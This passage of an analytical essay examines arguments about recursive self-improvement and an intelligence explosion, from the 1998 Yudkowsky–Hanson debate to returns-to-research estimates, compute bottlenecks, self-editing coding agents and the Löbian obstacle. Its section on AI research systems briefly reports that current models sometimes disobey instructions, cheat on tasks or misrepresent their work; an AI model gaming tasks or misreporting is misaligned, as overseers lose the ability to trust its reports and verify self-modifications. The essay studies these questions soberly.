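A loop of this kind can also stop almost immediately. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a compiler that makes programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might gain 20% and the second 3%, but after a few more the gains end, because the faster compiler has the same optimizations as the old one and has already applied them to itself. Yampolskiy reserves the term *recursive self-improvement* for a system that also improves its ability to improve, and knew of no working example in 2015. The compiler also illustrates Yudkowsky's first bottleneck, so he could accept the example. But it doesn't support the second half of his forecast, that a system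 which does learn new ways to improve itself will keep finding enough of them.

### Doublings that add up to four years

In *Staring Into The Singularity*, Yudkowsky had given the loop in a much simpler form. Researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Suppose the researchers are themselves computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

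2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years, computing speed is infinite.

In November 1996, Eugene Leitl, another member of the Extropians list, denied the premise that computer power was doubling every two years and said he thought the technology was already near saturation. Computers kept getting much faster, so he was wrong about that, but he was right that the sum relies on a trend nobody had given a reason to extend.

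In September 1998 Hanson called the passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. But he objected that it makes the pace of progress proportional to the amount of research. If the number of people in computer research doubled next year, he wrote, we wouldn't expect the doubling time to halve. Yudkowsky answered the same day that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that nothing justified extending the doublings forever, but he thought the scenario left out the most important thing, that the researchers might become more intelligent as well as faster.

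Hanson's comparison is a little unfair to the illustration. Twice as many researchers will duplicate some of each other's work, and they can't divide up reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Researchers who think twice as fast avoid both problems. The illustration's more doubtful assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of research.

To see how much depends on this, let each doubling take f times as much research as the one before. The researchers also work twice as fast each time, so each doubling lasts f/2 times as long as the last. If f is below 2, the doublings get shorter and their total is

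2 / (1 − f/2) years.

With f = 1 this gives Yudkowsky's four years, and with f = 1.5 it gives eight. At f = 2 the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes the same time. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

| f | r | First four doublings, in years | Time to become about 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no finite value | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | just under 4 years |
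| 1.5 | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | about 7.5 years |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | about 227 years |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the same calculation in months. In its version, AIs working as researchers write papers that make AI more efficient, so a fixed amount of hardware can run more of these researchers.

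The table's second column is the *returns to research effort*, r: how many times performance doubles each time the total research put into a technology doubles. If each doubling of performance takes f times the research of the last, the running total also grows by a factor of about f, so

r = 1 / log₂ f.

The tipping point, f = 2, therefore corresponds to r = 1. A self-improving system accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Yudkowsky's illustration sets f at 1, which means no diminishing returns.

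With f = 3, the system slows down only in percentage terms, and the amount it gains each year still rises. The yearly gain shrinks only when f is above 4. No constant value of f produces a ceiling, because the doublings never stop.

The infinity isn't a literal prediction either, since physics must limit how much intelligence a given computer can produce. Eventually, f has to rise above 2. In practice, the outcome depends on whether f is below 2 when AI takes over the research, and how far the system gets before f rises above 2.

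### Easy gains, steady growth and slow collaborators

Hanson's main objection was that people make the easiest improvements first. In his comment on Vinge, he suggested that many readers were imagining an engineer that works on making itself 1% smarter, a task that stays equally hard however smart the engineer becomes. He agreed that this case, f = 1, leads to infinity. But students learn the most valuable ideas first, so extra years of schooling add less and less. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century without accelerating. For decades computers made chip engineers more capable, but Moore's law didn't accelerate, because the engineers' tasks got harder too.

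Yudkowsky (2013) replied to such arguments that people have never been able to reinvest their gains in bigger or faster brains. That is a reasonable answer about students and factory workers, but Moore's law is a better test because engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, or received ones from ten years in the future. He doubted that their progress would change in proportion in either case, because they did most of the thinking in their heads.

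The measured returns support him. Forethought reports estimates of r of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. With r at 7, each doubling takes about 10% more research than the last. Chip design did get harder, as Hanson said, but slowly enough that progress would have accelerated enormously if the chips had been doing the research and if factories and experiments had kept up. Growth was steady because humans did the research, and their number grew at a modest rate.

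Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy has used chess to make a similar argument against an intelligence explosion. Chess programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and the quality of the algorithms both grew exponentially. But ratings are logarithmic, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially too. The relevant measure for self-improvement is how much useful research a system can do, and nobody knows how to convert a chess rating into that.

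Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, accepted the loop but asked why it should be explosive. He wrote that engineers already use each chip to design a faster one, and that this feedback has produced exponential growth. In the table's terms, he was asking why f should be below 2. Yudkowsky thought positive feedback tends to push things to extremes, but only some feedback does. He could have replied that the loop Sullivan described still had a human in it. A tool that speeds up one part of the work leaves the rest at its old pace, so experience with chip-design software is a poor guide to a system that does all the work.

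Max More raised what Yudkowsky considered the best objection in the debate. He was sure that people would build human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly become much smarter, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and cognitive scientists haven't managed to raise it. A faster mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of slower people, companies and institutions. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise their work first.

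Yudkowsky supported the first part of More's argument by observing that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that every kind of mind gets stuck around that level. He answered that the process that wires a brain is much simpler than the mind it produces, and that the mind can't edit the wiring. If there is a bottleneck, it limits the wiring process. A human-level AI with access to its own code would be in a different position. His answer explains why human scientists haven't improved themselves, but it doesn't show that they would succeed if they could edit their own neurons. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether he could improve himself that way, and thought he would probably cripple himself first.

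The point about waiting is harder to answer. If a tenth of a research project's time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster. But More also conceded that millions of fast human-level minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". That is close to the situation researchers now consider likely. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that if AI matched experts at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

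On 25 September Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky still had to "say how fast these opportunities would arrive" and how fast anyone would use them. A week earlier, Yudkowsky had estimated that with the computing power of a human brain and the staff of a Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. But Hanson was asking for quantities that other people could measure, and nobody else could check Yudkowsky's estimates of what he himself could do.

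### Estimates of the returns

Economists have since tried to measure them. They usually compare how fast the software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. For example, Forethought notes that the typical computer algorithm has become about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though Forethought advises treating that figure with particular caution.

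For AI itself, Forethought relies mostly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4 for programs that recognise images, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. If r is 1.4, each doubling would take 18% less time than the last. It would take 19% more time if r is 0.8, and a third less if r is 2.4. Epoch's central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

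Most of these figures count only savings in computing power. Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for new abilities and for improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all this progress while their hardware was also growing, and might have made much less without that growth. The final range allows for progress either speeding up (above 1) or leveling off (below 1), although more of it lies above 1. Forethought concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was "at least decently likely".

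Even the lower values of r would allow rapid change for a while. Suppose AI takes over the research when software is doubling every month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Forethought considers roughly comparable to the current pace of progress from all sources. With r at 3, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

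Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch, redid the estimates and were more doubtful of them. Using the number of published papers to measure research effort, they got central values above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but most of the ranges extended below 1. Papers are a poor measure because research in one field can help another. Residual connections, a design feature now standard in language models, came largely from research on vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the effort. The method also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. It makes no allowance for experiments that have to happen one after another, so with infinitely many brilliant researchers the equation predicts infinite progress in five minutes.

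As a check, they used figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. In their units, spending on computing grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. They guessed that computing accounted for two-thirds of research spending. Weighting computing and staff by their shares of spending gives growth in research effort of about 1.15, which makes r about 0.96. A small error in any of these numbers would push r above 1.

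Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave a range for each uncertain quantity and ran a model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. They assumed that full automation would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, and gave a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. A critic on LessWrong complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that readers would mistake a formal presentation for evidence. The model improves on I. J. Good's argument, which had no numbers, by showing which guesses matter. But the 60% figures reflect Davidson and Houlden's opinions and shouldn't be treated as measurements.

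Ho and Whitfill's paper-based values of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster within about a year and a half.

### Whether computing power is the limit

Limited hardware might well get in the way too. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a larger group of researchers can't simply run more experiments if the number of computers is fixed. This is a version of More's objection about waiting for results, and economists can calculate its effect.

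Ho and Whitfill give an example in which research output depends two-thirds on computing power and one-third on thinking, so doubling the thinking alone raises output by only about 26%. If self-improvement adds thinking but no hardware, only a third of the measured returns count. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.63, all below the tipping point. At 0.63, the slowest case in the table, becoming a thousand times faster takes 227 years instead of 20.

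Under a stricter assumption, extra thinking stops helping altogether past a certain point. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examines the formula that economists use for this:

output = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is computing power, L is thinking, and the halves give them equal weight. The number ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other, and as L grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and output levels off at (½)^(1/ρ) times K. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32, times the starting level. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That would rule out an unlimited speedup, but the limit is not reassuring, since a year's progress would take about twelve days.

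Nobody has measured ρ well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for leading AI companies. Using their baseline model, they estimated that thinking and computing power replace each other easily, in which case fixed hardware need not stop an explosion. But if useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest current models, computing power may still limit progress. Their data on wages and research computing were also thin.

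The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments show what will work at large scale. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments on bugs and bad ideas, and more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. On the other side, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most take the most computing power to find and confirm. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. That would be much better evidence than another estimate from old growth rates, though only a few companies could afford to run the experiment at full scale.

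Training time is another limit. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a developer has to finish one before the new model can help with the next. If every round took three months, even a k well above 1 would produce growth over years rather than days. Developers can shorten the rounds by using some of each efficiency gain to train faster instead of training a bigger model, or by improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much time these methods can save.

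Hardware won't stay fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The fixed-hardware calculations are meant to test only whether software alone could cause an explosion within weeks or months, before anyone had time to build more factories and data centres.

### AI systems that do AI research

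All these calculations assume full automation, which hasn't happened. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The second figure is more informative than the first, but it still implies only a small speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, all the work would get done about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would get done ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest.

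*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model. It treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, and separates two effects of better technology: AI gets more research done with each unit of computing power, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. The human-only tasks limit progress, and only new AI abilities can remove that limit, however efficient AI becomes. Many of the estimates of r measure mainly efficiency, so they leave out gains in capability, the half of the process Yudkowsky cared about most.

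The closest existing system to Yudkowsky's seed AI is a coding agent that rewrites itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let an agent edit its own program, tested each new version on programming problems and kept a collection of versions to build on. Its score on a standard set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. The agent improved the program it used to make improvements, whereas EURISKO had improved only its rules of thumb. But it could edit only its tools and procedures, and the underlying language model stayed the same. It therefore had not passed Yudkowsky's architectural bottleneck, and he expected the gains of such a system to run out.

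AI systems already do some research better than experts. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks that take seconds in 2023. Working on their own, AI systems have found better solutions to a problem in AI safety than people have. In some situations, they also predict more accurately than people which ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. In an early demonstration, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

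They are also unreliable. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. They also can't complete some tasks, so people have to step in. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cheating and false reports matter particularly for a self-improving system, which has to check that each change to itself worked before building on it.

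Chan and colleagues cite some tentative extrapolations of recent trends in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. But they add that AI that does well on benchmarks doesn't always speed up real work. How much AI speeds up the researchers who use it is a better guide to the strength of the self-improvement loop.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how strong the loop is now. They add up two effects of better algorithms on the discovery of further ones. The direct effect is that existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The indirect effect is that better algorithms make more capable AI models, which do more research. With people and hardware held constant, progress accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1% in total. In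 most industries the direct effect is well below 1%, so AI's help with research has to make up the difference for progress to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the acceleration to continue without more people and hardware, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising, however, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They add that it might be narrow, with AI getting much better at optimising AI research and only slightly better at anything else.

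Engineers' reports of their own speed-ups are weak evidence, but outsiders have little else to use. On 5 November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, the result was a subjective estimate for a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence might help other developers go faster.

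## If a mind can see some way ahead, how much further could a smarter one see?

A system could keep improving itself for years without producing anything that people had failed to imagine. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an unimaginable change was the foresight argument, which is about how far a mind can see, not how fast it improves. Since his own mind could see so far, Yudkowsky wrote in his post of 25 September 1998, "imagine how far the future can see into the future!" With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

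1. A present mind can foresee enormous changes, including molecular machines and programs that redesign themselves.
2. Those changes will produce minds much more intelligent than any present one.
3. The range of a mind's foresight grows with its intelligence, without a ceiling.
4. So future minds will see much further ahead than present ones do.
5. Future minds will carry out much of what they see, and present minds can't imagine what lies beyond their own range.
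6. So the coming revolution is unimaginable to present minds.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 3. Yudkowsky's only evidence for that step was how far ahead his own mind could see, and a single data point can't show how steeply foresight rises with intelligence. Each doubling of intelligence might add the same distance, just as each doubling of a chess program's speed adds the same amount to its search depth. A mind a thousand times more intelligent, which is about ten doublings, would then see only ten of those increments further.

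"See" can also mean working out what technology could do, predicting what will happen, or predicting one's own future thoughts, and these abilities have different limits.

### What is possible

Yudkowsky was mainly thinking about what is technically possible. He compared his view of AI with the work of Eric Drexler, the engineer who made molecular nanotechnology famous by working out what molecular machines could do long before anyone could build them. An engineer can calculate that the laws of physics permit a machine without knowing who will build it or when.

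A smarter mind would surely see more possibilities of this kind. The Riemann hypothesis followed from axioms that mathematicians had accepted for about a century, but nobody found a proof until November 2026, when Alpöge and Claude produced one that Lean's checkers accepted. Other possibilities presumably also follow from what people already know but are too hard for them to find.

Future technology also has limits, and people already know some of them. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, gave examples from physics. Under special relativity, a signal that travelled faster than light could also travel into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. In 1982 two groups used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen concluded that people can learn a great deal about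 the limits of future technology without knowing what that technology will be.

Nielsen took another example from the theory of computation, the Succinct Circuit Value problem, which is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. A few hundred symbols can describe a circuit with more components than there are atoms in the visible universe, and theorists have proved that no ordinary algorithm solves every case efficiently. Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable.

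These limits still leave a lot of room for smarter minds. The theorem about circuits is about the hardest cases, which a clever solver might rarely meet. No algorithm can settle every mathematical question, but Alpöge and Claude were able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. So as a claim about technical possibility, step 3 is roughly right if it means only that the ceiling is well above the human level.

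### What will happen

Prediction is much less responsive to intelligence. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow exponentially. Suppose they double every two days. If the error starts at e, and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts

T = 2 × log₂(E / e) days.

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the present a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by 2 × log₂ 1000 days, or about 20. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20. To see one more year ahead, the forecaster would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate. The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. If so, each improvement adds less time than the last, and the total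 never exceeds a few weeks.

How far ahead anyone can predict depends at least as much on the system as on the forecaster. A smarter weather forecaster could build a better model and choose better things to measure, but the remaining errors would still grow at the same rate. Astronomers, by contrast, can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

People are somewhere in between. *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017), a post on a computer-science blog, describes a model that predicts chess players' moves. It uses the values that strong chess programs give to each possible move and a few numbers that represent the player's skill, and it gives only a probability for each move. Those programs play far better than any human, but outplaying someone is clearly a different skill from predicting them, because knowing the best move isn't enough to tell which worse one a tired player will choose. A model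 with more information about the player would predict better, so this isn't a fixed limit.

A powerful mind can also predict the future by controlling it. A driver can say where a car will be in an hour, although nobody could predict its path if the driver let go of the wheel. Yudkowsky expected future minds to have almost unlimited control over matter, so this argument is probably the best defence of step 3 as a claim about events.

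The defence is weaker if several such minds want different things, because each has to predict the others. If one mind predicts another's choice, and the other works out the prediction and does the opposite, no definite prediction can be right. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, explains that classical ideal reasoners have to be larger than whatever they model, so they can't consider hypotheses about themselves or their equals. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. When any definite answer would make itself false, the device answers at random. Evenly matched minds might therefore sometimes do no better than a coin toss at predicting one another, however intelligent they became.

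### Is the far side unknowable?

The foresight argument is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity is unknowable. Yudkowsky listed unknowability as a feature of his version, along with superhuman intelligence, changes in the basic rules and positive feedback. But he also forecast that superhuman minds would develop nanotechnology and could turn the planet into a computer. He had no basis for that forecast, or for step 4, unless present minds can know something about smarter ones, in which case the revolution isn't completely unimaginable. Perhaps he meant that people can foresee such minds' abilities but not how they will use them.

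Bostrom thought people could partly foresee that too. A superintelligence would have goals, probably those of its makers, and would arrange the world to satisfy them. A forecaster could therefore list the plausible goals and work out what sort of world would best satisfy each. He also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. And he pointed out that if people could predict nothing, they would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions.

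Bostrom's method requires the forecaster to know the superintelligence's goals. In July 1998 Dan Clemmensen, another member of the Extropians list, had made this complaint about a paper in which Hanson derived predictions mathematically. Clemmensen praised the reasoning but thought it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about a superintelligence's structure and motives. Bostrom allowed that developers might accidentally give a superintelligence the wrong goals. Current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions or misreport their work, which makes that look like a serious possibility.

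Hanson objected to the idea of a wall that blocks all view of the future. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem unable to think abstractly, whereas people can, and can also pool what they know. Groups already run systems that no single member understands. He expected the future to become foggier with distance, as it always has.

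Hal Finney, another participant, argued that even insects predict people fairly well for their own purposes. A butterfly's rule of avoiding large animals protects it from people who want to catch it, and ants and cockroaches thrive around humans. People might find similarly crude rules that work for superhuman minds. But the butterfly's rule evolved in response to dangers its ancestors had met, and it doesn't protect against insecticide or a plough. Finney's examples also include only insects whose rules happened to keep working.

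Michael Lorrey thought the Singularity would always be in the future, like a horizon that recedes as people approach it, because technology would make people more intelligent and they would see further. This might be true for those who keep up, but it offers little to anyone who doesn't. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would experience something more like a horizon. But he doubted that this would feel like the same person moving on to better things, and compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child.

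Vinge also admitted to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He had come to think that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but supplied with ideas by extraordinarily good intuition. That would extend the human situation, since people already depend on mental processes they can't observe. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to timing.

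### Following a smarter mind step by step

Damien Sullivan argued more generally that people could understand any AI. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. Sullivan wrote in July 1998 that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". He accepted that the understanding might come too late to be useful, just as an old computer might be too slow to break codes that a new one changed every day.

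Yudkowsky answered this type of argument in September by asking whether a trained, immortal chimpanzee that simulated your brain by hand could understand your thoughts. He also asked why Aristotle couldn't have used the same argument to predict the twentieth century. The chimpanzee example is a good reply, because the chimpanzee could carry out every step of the computation correctly without understanding what the brain was thinking about. The Aristotle example is weaker, because he had no description of the twentieth century to simulate.

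Time matters as well. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person checking one position a second, without sleeping, would need over six years to reproduce one second of its search, and more than a thousand years to reproduce the search for a three-minute move. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped to create, asks whether Deep Blue is really better than people at chess if they could do all its calculations on paper. It is better in a game with a clock, because a person would run out of time to do those calculations.

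A theorem in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that a program can't escape the limits of computation by rewriting itself, however many times it does this. One fixed program can simulate the entire process, rewriting included, so it can work out anything the process can. For example, no amount of self-improvement will produce a program that can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. Sullivan was therefore right that no computer program is in a class above all the others. But the theorem doesn't imply that all programs perform equally well or that they will run out of useful improvements, and Yudkowsky's argument needs only differences in performance.

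### Knowing the result without the moves

Later writers separated the question of what a smarter mind will do from the question of what will happen as a result. The 1998 debate had often combined the two. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with chess. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. A weaker player therefore can't predict all its moves, but can still be confident that it will win.

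Suppose that on each turn you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your estimates. On any single turn, you would assign the same probabilities to both players' moves. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

If Deep Blue makes a move that surprises you, it has probably found something good that you missed, and your position is worse than you thought, whereas the same surprise from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your list of probabilities leaves out your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to winning.

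This gives Vinge's claim a precise form that is compatible with Bostrom's method. As an agent gets smarter, an observer becomes less able to predict its actions but more able to predict whether it will reach its goal. Arbital adds that an observer can sometimes recognise good design without knowing the goal. Superconducting cables in an alien machine would suggest an efficient way to move electricity, even if nobody knew what the electricity was for. The uncertainty about an agent's actions can disappear in a very simple game such as tic-tac-toe, because people already know the best way to play.

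The main thing we can still predict is the outcome the agent is trying to achieve. You can know that Deep Blue will win without knowing which pieces will be left on the board. If a superintelligence's plans affected people only as a side effect, those people might know very little about what would happen to them, even if they correctly predicted that it would reach its goal.

### Trusting a smarter successor

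Minds have the same trouble predicting their own thoughts. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know what it will think, or it wouldn't need the minute, but it has to believe that its further thinking will be aimed at winning the game. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit, because a smarter player's next thoughts are smarter too. Step 3 therefore fails when a mind tries to predict its own thoughts in detail.

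A self-improving AI would face this problem each time it designed a successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), an AI that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The AI designing the successor therefore has to reason about it more abstractly, and researchers have mostly modelled such reasoning with formal proofs.

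Suppose an AI acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Since it can't check every future action in advance, it needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves is true. For any particular statement S, the guarantee would be:

If T proves S, then S is true.

This looks harmless, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this sentence only if it can already prove S. The result follows from Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

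1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged system can now prove that T doesn't prove S.
3. That is equivalent to proving that the enlarged system is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent.
5. So assuming that S is false leads to a contradiction in T, which means T proves S.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement. An AI that relies on such a system can therefore approve an action by its successor only after proving that the particular action is safe, which requires knowing what the action is.

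Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this the Löbian obstacle. An AI can avoid it by giving its successor a weaker proof system that its own system can prove sound, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid it, though they thought these only partly solved the underlying problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine can't even confirm that its current reasoning is sound. It suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or limiting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite.

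The obstacle prevents one kind of certainty, which a mind may not need. People trust the conclusions they will reach tomorrow without proof that they will reason correctly. MIRI itself thought real AI systems were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* finds it plausible that a system that makes estimates and revises them when it meets new arguments could trust itself. Logicians have also made some progress. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two logics that avoid the problem.

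In practice, developers test a new version instead of proving that it is better, but testing also has limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic check can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A check can succeed if it judges only a limited number of candidates by how they behave in a limited time. But then each accepted change in a series can raise the measured score while making the system worse.

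This theorem rules out a general method for recognising every improvement in advance, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. A system could still improve a great deal by using a cautious check that rejects all the bad changes and some of the good ones.

A self-improving mind may also be unable to tell how much further it can go. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes two agents that are indistinguishable through their first successful self-modification. After that, one has a chance of improving again, but nothing the other tries has any effect. The example is artificial, but in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a similar problem in coding agents that edit their own programs. An agent's current benchmark score was a poor guide to how much it could still improve itself. They propose judging an agent by the performance of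 its descendants, which requires building some of them first.

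## Should the claim be judged by mechanism or by past cases of growth?

In 1998 nobody could build a seed AI and observe its successors, so a forecaster had to reason either from how such a system would work or from how comparable things had grown. Yudkowsky took the first approach, working from his own design, and Hanson took the second. Each thought the other's evidence nearly worthless.

### Simulations and analogies

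In mid-September Hanson asked which other kinds of growing intelligence Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, and suggested ten, including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals, scientific progress and AI research itself. Yudkowsky answered on 17 September, "None, of course." He said he had written a design for an AI, so he didn't need to reason from analogies. He applied the same rule to his own side, calling the argument from Moore's law specious unless it came from a researcher who could describe how engineers would reach each level of computing power.

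He also admitted that his theory had advanced "enough to disprove, but not to prove". That is a serious limitation, because nobody can work out how fast a Singularity would happen just by finding flaws in the arguments against it.

By 25 September his null hypothesis was that no analogy holds between intelligence and superintelligence, and he put the burden of disproving it on Hanson. Hanson replied that if no analogies hold, "you have no basis for saying anything about it". Hanson took "superintelligent" to mean just "more intelligent", and he thought people had plenty of experience with that, since pupils get smarter at school, firms as they adapt to their markets, research fields as they collect ideas, and species as they evolve.

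These cases are evidence about how quickly things usually gain intelligence. But in most of them, whatever does the improving stays much the same, as Yudkowsky had already argued about evolution. Research fields come closest to a seed AI, because good ideas help researchers find more good ideas, but the researchers are always working with human brains.

Yudkowsky then partly conceded, allowing "small analogies" to the laws of physics and to how brains process information, as opposed to big ones "to entire civilizations". At that level, he wrote, one works with rules, and so with simulations. Hanson accepted small analogies, provided Yudkowsky stated them and explained why he had chosen them over others.

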